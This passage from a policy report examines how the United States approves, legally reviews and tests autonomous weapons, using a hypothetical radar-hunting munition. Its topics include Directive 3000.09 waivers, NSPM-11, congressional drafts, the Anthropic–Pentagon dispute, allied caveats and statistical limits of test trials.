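- human-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include some jammers.

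The directive does not cover mines. The radar-hunting munition fits none of the exemptions, because it searches for targets and can attack them without supervision. Removing the ten-minute mode would make the munition semi-autonomous, and the Air Force could then skip both reviews.

The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, since their crews have so little time to react. But Patriot would presumably qualify, and it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption depends on a weapon's intended target, and one meant for missiles can still hit a crewed aircraft.

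Pentagon guidance must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials from the policy, research, acquisition, testing, AI and legal offices and the Joint Staff can advise on borderline cases, but only when a service or agency asks. A service that wants its weapon quickly therefore has some influence over whether anyone more senior reviews it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. On a plain reading, the waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply.

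Congress has recently imposed three reporting requirements on this process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026): notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the waiver notice must also arrive within 30 days, be unclassified, and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. This makes waivers harder to hide, but Congress gets no chance to object first, and a munition could fly its first missions before the notice arrives.

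The public can read the criteria for approving these weapons but can't see how strictly officials apply them. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

### What the lawyers check

The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 doesn't bind it, but Pentagon policy still requires legal reviews of weapons. Lawyers in the sponsoring service usually do these reviews. For a weapon that needs senior review, they coordinate with the Pentagon's general counsel.

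Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, the lawyers mainly ask whether the weapon is meant to cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it. They judge its intended use, not every possible misuse. A munition that can lawfully attack radars in an empty desert could pass the review, although launching it over a crowded city might be unlawful.

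This division of labour works fairly well for a rifle because the soldier makes the judgements that the reviewers left open. An autonomous munition relies partly on software to tell a radar from something else, so reviewers need to know how often the software fails and in what surroundings. They could, for example, approve the munition only for use against listed radar types and only where planners have recent reconnaissance. Such conditions help only if the people who write the ROE receive them.

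Once a campaign begins, other lawyers advise commanders on targets and ROE. They can say a strike would be unlawful, but the commander decides and takes responsibility. Ignoring written legal advice is risky for an officer's career, which gives the advice some force. Its force also depends on whether lawyers feel safe giving unwelcome advice. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want lawyers to act as roadblocks. It is hard to know how much this has changed the advice commanders get.

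### From standing rules to a mission

American forces start from standing rules of engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues with the defense secretary's approval. The military has released the main part of the 2005 edition but keeps the details classified. Under these rules, every unit commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit, and forces may attack any group that the proper authority has declared hostile.

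For a particular campaign, commanders ask for "supplemental measures", which can allow or restrict certain weapons, targets or tactics. The president or the defense secretary must approve some of these, and the combatant commander can approve others. Lower-level officers may tighten the rules for their own troops but can't loosen them. In the radar hunt, the combatant commander might forbid strikes near a neutral border and let only a division commander authorize the ten-minute mode. The division's staff would then add the excluded zones around the town and the airport.

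Under the standing rules, a commander may generally use any available lawful weapon unless someone higher up has restricted it. If the ROE for a campaign don't mention the new munition, a commander who has it in stock can probably use it within the limits of its approval. That default is sensible for a familiar bomb, but for the first combat use of an autonomous weapon it would be safer to reverse it, so that nobody may launch the weapon until the combatant commander has said in writing what it is for.

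### The changes of 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in military and intelligence work. It ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and calls for a review of the directive every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the aim is for autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

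The deadline was 3 September. As of 9 December, no updated directive appears to be public, so nobody outside the government knows what a new one would change. Congress may learn of any changes before the public does because of the 30-day notice rule.

The update could be minor. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, an official called the new version "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. But attitudes have changed since then. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

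Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11. The letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), warns that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from AI that only recommends targets?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether enemies might use accidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allies' bases and airspace?
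3. How is it balancing speed against the danger that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into hitting friends or civilians?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies been told about autonomous weapons in, or passing through, their territory, and how regularly?
6. Who is responsible for reducing civilian harm from these weapons, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office for such systems, have its own staff for this?

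The second and third questions involve a danger that an average error rate doesn't measure. If one mistaken strike could lead an ally to close an airbase, an enemy has a reason to cause one, perhaps by placing a decoy transmitter on a school. The harm from a mistaken strike then includes the loss of the base, and the enemy has some control over when the strike happens.

The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger future role in choosing targets, according to a June Bloomberg report described second-hand in the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). The Life.ru headline makes the stronger claim that the Pentagon will entrust AI with the choice. A "larger role" could mean anything from sorting satellite pictures to recommending strikes. Weapons aren't approved through doctrine, so the munition would still need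 its reviews. But staff train on doctrine, and it shapes how much checking they consider normal.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says that without legislation Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". According to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), the start-up funds are supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

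Deveraux wants one owner for training and doctrine, and a single headquarters could fill that role. It would also notice a fault shared by two services' drones sooner than either service would alone. But the memo describes its mission partly as helping to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed weapons, and an organisation judged by how many drones it delivers shouldn't also decide whether they are safe enough. Moving that decision into the new command would be a mistake, because the current senior reviews at least involve officials with other responsibilities.

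*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes another powerful post that Hegseth had already created in the summer, a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to senior leadership. So the Pentagon has been adding people whose job is to speed up work on these weapons, but it is less clear who has gained the power to slow that work.

### What Congress might put into law

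The directive is only a policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of it into law through its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would:

- turn the existing senior review process into a legal requirement
- require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and termination by operators, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
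- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and it would have the test office confirm that they work as expected against an adapting enemy. It also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text doesn't spell out what that judgment would look like. The list of required features helps a little, because a tester can check for an abort button more easily than for good judgment.

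One of those features, the ability to accept supervision, could be a legal problem for the radar-hunting munition. If the rule requires only that a weapon be able to accept supervision, the munition complies because an operator supervises it while the link works, but if someone must be able to stop it at every moment, its ten-minute mode is illegal. Lawmakers should state explicitly which they mean, since the ability to attack despite jamming is among the main reasons to want autonomy.

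The near-miss repository may be the most valuable item. Wrong attacks should be rare, so a force that studies only those will learn slowly. Near misses could reveal the same fault before anyone dies. Records such as the Patriot crews' reported close calls in 1991 might have changed what the Army did before 2003.

The House committee's version would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports people's decisions about force, including planning, developing targets and recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate's draft, by contrast, concentrates on the weapon and writes requirements into law instead of leaving their content to the Pentagon. A rule about fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, who died because people accepted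 a machine's classification.

The House passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 22 July, mainly along party lines, while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) calls this text the final compromise, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) says that the two chambers still differ. The bill was not law as of 9 December.

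It is unclear whether the Senate committee's rules survived the negotiations. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous anti-drone weapons and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, but no general framework for autonomous weapons. Negotiators could have put one elsewhere in the bill, since last year's rule on waivers was among the general provisions.

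The HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Congress in June, defines a weapon's "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over it. A pre-committed protocol also needs to name one person as responsible. But the highest-ranking officer may be a general who has never seen the mission plan, so the protocol should also name whoever approved the launch.

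### Can a supplier set limits?

The companies that make the software may also want a say. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

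Anthropic's main argument about autonomous weapons was technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that they might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. A promise to stay within the law also gives a supplier limited reassurance, because American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite the directive that governs them.

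The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a company must not dictate how the military makes operational decisions. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not a chief executive. Commanders also need to know that software won't stop working during an operation because a supplier objects. The phrase "fully autonomous weapon" is also vague enough that the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether it covers missile defence.

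The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These cases concern the government's power to punish or exclude a supplier, and neither ruling settles how much autonomy a weapon should have.

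NSPM-11 strengthens the government's position. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, contracts must prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies, though waivers of up to a year are allowed.

Limits set by a supplier are a weak basis for engagement rules because they apply only to that company's product, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that doesn't ask for them. But a supplier's view of its own product's reliability is evidence. If a model's maker says the model isn't ready to select targets, the officials at the fielding review should have to answer that warning in writing, even if they are free to disagree.

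Other reviews of military AI may not fill the gap. The 2026 defence act requires an assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues note that the assessment covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and isn't due until January 2028. A model inside a specialised munition might have far fewer users.

### Britain and China

Britain's policy resembles the American one in principle. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate", so the British statement similarly leaves open whether planning before launch counts as involvement.

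Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to review new weapons. Military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, carry out the reviews. A 2024 ministry directive on dependable AI also calls for senior officers responsible for AI in each part of defence. Britain doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of the American rule that three named officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice.

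In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it describes by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. China would accept other autonomous weapons if they stay under human control and people can suspend them.

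If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing, since few armies want a weapon they can't turn off. It wouldn't cover the radar-hunting munition, because that munition attacks only listed targets and doesn't learn in flight. China must also review new weapons because it has joined Additional Protocol I, but it publishes little about how it reviews them. Outsiders can't tell which Chinese officer would approve such a munition or what evidence that officer would need.

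The United States publishes much more about its procedure than China does. That makes the American system easier to criticise and gives Congress something to enforce. But it doesn't prove that American reviewers are stricter, because none of these countries routinely publishes the results of its reviews.

### When allies fight together

In a NATO operation, the member states agree on shared ROE, and each country can then add restrictions for its own forces, known as national caveats. A country in a coalition may also have a "red card holder" at the coalition's headquarters, an officer who can refuse a mission on its behalf. The shared ROE are therefore an upper limit on what each country's forces may do, and a country with stricter laws or policies permits less.

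Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the CBU-105 because it scatters too many submunitions. In a joint campaign, American aircraft may drop the weapon but British aircraft may not. British troops may fight alongside the Americans, but a British officer who controls the choice of weapon may not ask for a CBU-105.

Autonomous weapons make such arrangements harder because allies often share data. Suppose the United States supplies the munitions for the radar hunt, a second country supplies the reconnaissance, and a third owns the airfield. The second country requires a person to approve every attack. If its caveat says only "our forces will not operate autonomous weapons," it doesn't settle whether the Americans may use its pictures to decide where the ten-minute mode is safe. The third country might allow the flights but forbid the munitions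 to attack unsupervised near its border, and the crew would have to load that restriction before launch.

Allies also have an interest in the rules for weapons they don't operate. The Tornado's crew were British, and an American battery's criteria classified their aircraft as a missile. Any country flying near a partner's autonomous weapon could reasonably expect to see the target profile and stop conditions in advance. Secrecy is an obstacle, because an enemy who learned the target profile would know what to imitate. Partners could still share the results of tests against each other's aircraft and vehicles without revealing how the software works.

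### How high should approval go?

One argument for having senior officials approve the weapon is that they are far from the fighting. A vice chairman in Washington isn't under pressure from that day's aircraft losses and can compare the munition with other weapons. Senior officials also have to consider consequences beyond the battle, such as an ally closing its bases. Congress also knows whom to question, because there are few of them.

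The case for delegation is that senior officials are slow and often know little about the place where the weapon will fight. Delay can get people killed when the weapon is defensive, because a base stays exposed to drones while it waits for a weapon to shoot them down. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes approvals for buying and fielding such weapons as historically lengthy, and Hegseth issued guidance in November to reform them. Deveraux similarly warns against keeping the decision to release a weapon on the battlefield at too high a level.

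These arguments mostly concern different decisions. Every commander who might use the munition faces much the same question about how often the software mistakes a tractor for a radar, and answering it takes data and specialists. Senior reviewers are well placed to answer it once for everyone. They can't know that a market near the target moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, but a local commander's staff might.

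Senior officials should probably set the permitted target types, the maximum error rate and what the munition does if it loses its communications link. Field commanders would choose the place, the time and the number of munitions within those limits. Commanders would have to ask the senior officials to loosen a limit, so the officials need a deputy who can handle requests at night. Without one, commanders will have good reason to resent the arrangement.

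First combat use deserves an exception. The combatant commander could personally approve each launch for the first few missions, then delegate approval once analysts have examined the results. This would delay the radar hunt by perhaps an hour, during which the enemy might move a radar. Personal approval is usually worth that delay for an offensive weapon with no combat record. A ship under missile attack can't wait an hour for approval to use a defensive weapon, so the commander would have to approve that weapon's first use before the ship sails.

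## How can the weapon be tested before war?

A commander who personally approves a new weapon's first launches has only peacetime tests to go on. For the munition in the fictional radar hunt, those tests should show how often it would attack the wrong thing and whether it reliably stops at its boundary and time limit. Good results on one don't guarantee good results on the other, since a munition that always stops on time may still mistake a tractor for a radar and attack it.

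### From simulation to mock battles

Testers generally begin with cheap tests and move towards realistic ones, going back a stage when they find a fault.

In *simulation*, software stands in for the munition and its surroundings, so engineers can run thousands of missions overnight. They can cancel a mission at any second of the flight or put a school bus next to a radar. This is a good way to find faults in the logic, such as a ten-minute timer that restarts whenever the lost link briefly returns. But a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include, so a simulated cancel order always arrives unless somebody has programmed it to fail.

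Engineers then connect *real components to simulated surroundings*. The munition's computer, radio and seeker sit on a bench while other equipment feeds them artificial signals. Engineers might find that the computer takes four seconds to carry out a cancel order, rather than the half second used in the simulation, a delay that matters if the munition is already diving. Bench tests don't show how cold, vibration and rain affect the same parts in flight.

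In *range trials*, testers fly the complete munition over closed land, usually without explosive. They can cut its link, feed it a false position or drive a truck into the search area, and see whether it breaks off the attack. These trials give the first physical evidence of whether it stays within its boundary and follows its lost-link rule. However, a range has few vehicles and no town, and safety rules limit how much jamming testers can do.

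*Live fire* uses a real warhead on a real target. It shows how far fragments fly, which planners need to know to draw the zone around the town, and whether the munition destroys itself at the disposal area. Each test uses up a munition, so there are rarely enough tests to measure an error rate.

In *operational trials*, ordinary troops run a realistic mission while another team plays the enemy and tries to defeat the weapon. These trials can reveal that a rule works alone but fails in a busy headquarters, or that the enemy team can trigger a stop condition whenever it likes. But the team has only its own equipment and ideas, and a real enemy may have better ones. (Trials that focus on the operators and commanders themselves are a separate subject.)

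At every stage, testers learn whether a stop condition works only if the event that triggers it happens. For example, three thousand flights with a working link do not test the lost-link rule.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon makes an error in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Testers usually want to rule out any error rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so they solve

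(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean trials, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Turned round, it gives the number of clean trials that a threshold needs:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
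|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,100 | about 15,300 |
| 1 in 52,000 | about 156,000 |

The last two rates are the ones the camera software in the radar hunt would need for 99% of its flags to be correct, the first if there are 20 radars among 1,000 vehicles and the second if there are two.

Errors during testing increase the number of trials needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, to about 4,740 with one error and about 6,300 with two. Even a weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true error rate of about 1 in 58,000.

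Testers should decide in advance how many trials to run and how many errors to allow. If the manufacturer can restart the count after every error, a weapon exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The cost of running this many trials depends on what counts as a trial. For the camera software, a trial is one ordinary vehicle in view, and an aircraft carrying the same camera could film 15,300 of them. If a trial is a complete attack that destroys a munition costing, say, $100,000, 3,000 trials cost $300 million, which no programme is likely to pay to test a cheap drone.

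Stop conditions are easier to test because testers can cause the event that triggers them. If they cut the link 300 times and the munition behaves correctly every time, they can put the failure rate below 1%. If the link fails on one real flight in ten, the munition would then lose the link and break the rule on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Waiting for 300 link failures to happen by chance would have taken about 3,000 flights.

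### Why 3,000 trials may count as 30

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers choose 30 farmyards and film each one 100 times. If the software always gives the same answer for the same farmyard, they have 30 independent results instead of 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Trials that repeat scenes usually fall somewhere in between. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per scene and *ρ* (rho) measures how similar the results within a scene are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 trials per scene and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1%. This is a rough guide when errors are rare, but it shows that even slight similarity within scenes can make a large test much less informative.

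This problem is worse in simulation. Engineers can turn one digital farm into 100,000 scenes by changing the rain, the light and the position of the tractor, but every scene uses the same digital tractor. If real tractors look more like radars than that one does, all 100,000 results are wrong in the same way, and running more scenes with the same tractor won't correct the error.

The best way to check a simulation is to run some of its scenes on a range and compare the results. If the simulation predicts which real scenes will cause mistakes, its other results deserve some weight. If it doesn't, engineers can still use it to look for faults, but they shouldn't use its runs without mistakes to claim a low error rate.

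### What changes between the range and the war

Even 15,300 independent trials set a bound only for the mix of scenes tested. If testers filmed vehicles in a desert in June, they know little about how the weapon will perform on farmland in September, when combine harvesters are on the roads. Engineers call this kind of shift *data drift*.

Deception is harder to allow for because an enemy chooses what the weapon sees. A disguise that fools the software but occurs by chance in only one scene out of 10,000 will probably not turn up in 3,000 random trials, yet an enemy who discovers it could use it on every road. Testers therefore need a separate team to search for weaknesses. If that team finds none, the result shows only that those people couldn't find one in the time they had.

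Other weapons can cause failures that testing the munition by itself would not reveal. In the radar hunt, a friendly aircraft might switch on a jammer to protect itself, which would cut the links of all 12 munitions at once. The munitions in the eastern half would then start attacking on their own.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten settings with three options each can combine in 59,049 ways. *Combinatorial testing* instead covers all combinations up to a chosen size, such as pairs or triples. For these ten settings, about 15 well-chosen tests can include every pair of options from different settings. This method doesn't measure the error rate, but it can find bad combinations with few tests. A test that paired Patriot's automatic mode with launchers on standby might have exposed the danger before the F/A-18 accident.

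Software updates complicate testing because the trials the weapon passed without failures were of the old version. An update may improve average performance but make the software worse at recognizing one vehicle that the old version always identified correctly. If engineers issue an update every month, they may never finish testing one version before they replace it.

Repeating everything after each change would discourage useful repairs, so the new tests should match the change:

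- *New recognition software*: repeat the full count of recognition trials, mostly on stored recordings that the developers haven't seen.
- *New navigation, radio or timer software*: repeat the boundary, cancellation and lost-link tests on real components, and some of them in flight.
- *A new region, season or target type*: collect fresh local scenes before relying on the old error rate.
- *A new enemy trick, or a new friendly system nearby*: run trials against it, and suspend the unsupervised mode until they are finished.

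The Department of Defense already requires further testing of any change made after a weapon's first operational tests, to make sure the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's test office may also order new operational tests of the whole system if engineers change how the weapon moves between operating states, such as searching, attacking or returning. This is sensible, because a small code edit could let a munition go from returning back to attacking.

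### The Pentagon's test guidance

The most detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its most useful requirement is that testers keep one set of examples hidden from developers. Developers train their software on one set, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The hidden set may not contain any example from those three, and it must include unfamiliar ones. Without it, developers could adjust the software until it passed.

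The manual also requires testers to examine how the AI works inside the complete weapon, consider the consequences of its errors, and detect data drift after fielding. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or fooling its sensors. Program managers must write down which events will trigger new tests.

The manual has two large gaps. It lets each programme define how much testing is adequate, so two similar drones could face very different standards. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. A munition that learned its search tactics through reinforcement learning would still need tests under Directive 3000.09, but its testers would have less guidance.

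The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding advice for earlier stages of development. It recommends simulation, adversarial testing and *runtime assurance*, in which a simpler, separate program monitors the complicated one and takes over if it approaches a limit. Runtime assurance suits mission limits well because testers can check a small program that only enforces a boundary far more thoroughly than they can check recognition software. The guidebook also notes that when nobody controls a system continuously, responsibility for safety moves from the user towards designers, developers and testers.

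*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the auditors that Pentagon projects, some of them for recognising targets, didn't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

### Measuring obedience to a commander's intent

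A weapon can stay inside its boundary and still do something its commander didn't want. In the radar hunt, a radar that switches itself off serves the commander's purpose, but a test that counts destroyed radars would score that outcome as a failure.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV, which doesn't build weapons. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes its goal as benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, with adherence to the commander's intent as "a key facet". When DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, the programme's manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme lasts 24 months, so it should be near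 its end.

Some of the contractors have published related research, although it isn't always clear which work ASIMOV paid for. The most concrete result is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded study. Several of the researchers work for Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor. The team broke five Pentagon principles for AI down into 135 things that a computer can measure, and tried the method on a simulated four-rotor drone looking for targets such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty. The configurations differed in things like the number of civilians and their distance from the target.

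The drone was good at classifying objects and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets when bystanders were nearby, even in easy configurations, and Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be. A test that measured only mission success would have missed this problem. In a smaller demonstration, the researchers changed only the order of the drone's priorities, and the drone changed its search. This is a first step towards measuring how well a drone follows intent, though a written priority list is the easiest kind of intent to follow.

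REBAR's overall score can rise when a drone fails a check, so it can mislead if quoted without the separate "confidence" figure. The score is the lowest difficulty rating among the checks the drone passes. In a worked example, a drone passes checks rated 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest check, which drops out of the calculation, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence figure falls from 100% to 67%.

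The sample is also small. Even if the drone had made no errors in 215 independent runs, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.4%. Diller and colleagues add that simulation can't measure the reliability of a physical kill switch, which is a serious limitation for work on stop conditions.

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way to combine many ethical measurements when no human can judge every simulated choice. The work comes from the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor. Each measurement's weight is calculated from how much it varies, so casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. This may be reasonable for choosing between courses of action, since a harm common to all of them is no reason to prefer one. But it would be perverse for deciding whether to field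 a weapon, because high casualties in every scenario are the best reason to reject it.

All this work took place in simulation. Outsiders can learn much less about how real weapons perform, because the Pentagon classifies some test findings. By 31 July 2026 it had also removed all of its test office's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

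### The independent test office

Several groups test a new weapon. The manufacturer tests it first, and government developmental testers then look for faults while the design can still change. Each armed service has an agency for operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these agencies' work, approves the test plans for major weapons, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

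The testers' independence from the programme office matters because small choices about scoring can decide the result. The testers must judge, for example, whether 100 passes over one farmyard count as one trial or 100, and whether attacking an empty shed counts as an error. A programme office that is behind schedule has a reason to prefer the answers that make the weapon look better.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered large cuts to DOT&E. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that its authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, which quotes the auditors, the cuts raised the risk that troops would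 receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

Funding for operational testing may shrink too. In the Pentagon's research budget, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the request for operational testing falls by two-thirds, from $336 million in fiscal 2026 to $112 million in 2027, while the request for all research, development and testing rises from $210 billion to $344 billion. Congress decides the final amount. A law passed in December 2025 already requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the Senate committee's draft rules on autonomous weapons would give the office more work.

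Hegseth argues that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of good weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials reply that the cuts might speed up fielding but risk losing independent oversight. Some duplication probably existed, since the services run their own tests. But cheap drones tend to go through fast-track programmes, and as of February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of those. New autonomous weapons are a poor place to start removing duplication, because their testers have the least experience to draw on.

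### Is limited first use a kind of test?

One response to these difficulties is to field the weapon sooner, use it sparingly and learn from the results. A test range can't supply the enemy's real decoys and jamming, and if aircraft are being lost to the radars, months of extra trials mean more losses. A few early missions in a remote area could expose problems before an army buys thousands of munitions. President Trump's June memorandum leans toward this approach. Senator Gallego's office quotes its aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

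The objection is that this moves testing into combat, where civilians who never agreed to the risk share it. Early missions also provide little statistical evidence. If all 12 munitions in the radar hunt attacked correctly, the 95% upper bound on their error rate would still be 22%. A weapon that is wrong one time in ten has a 28% chance of a flawless first mission, which may well lead a commander to trust the weapon too much. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take 250 such missions without an error. Combat records are also worse than test records, because nobody placed the targets, so someone has to work out afterwards what the weapon hit.

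Limited first use is therefore a reasonable way to discover enemy tricks and large faults, but not to show that errors are rare. It should follow the peacetime trials and shouldn't replace any of them.

The air force could also learn from a real war more safely by flying the munitions over the area without warheads and recording what they would have attacked. Analysts would compare those choices with other intelligence, and a mistaken choice would hurt nobody. This would test the software against local vehicles and real deception, and against jamming if the munitions returned with their recordings. The drawbacks are that the enemy might shoot one down and study it, and that the radars would survive a little longer.

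After that, the munitions could carry warheads but attack only with an operator's approval, while the software records what it would have done on its own. The ten-minute unsupervised mode would come last, starting over places where a wrong attack is least likely to hurt civilians, such as an isolated military base.

Commanders can usually postpone an attack until these steps are finished, but not the defence of a base. If missiles are already hitting the base, a partly tested weapon may be safer than none, at least where friendly and civilian aircraft can stay away.

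## How can the people and the rules be tested before war?

A munition can pass every trial and still kill the wrong people if an operator approves a bad attack or a commander misreads the rules. The rules may also contradict each other or fail to cover the case at hand.

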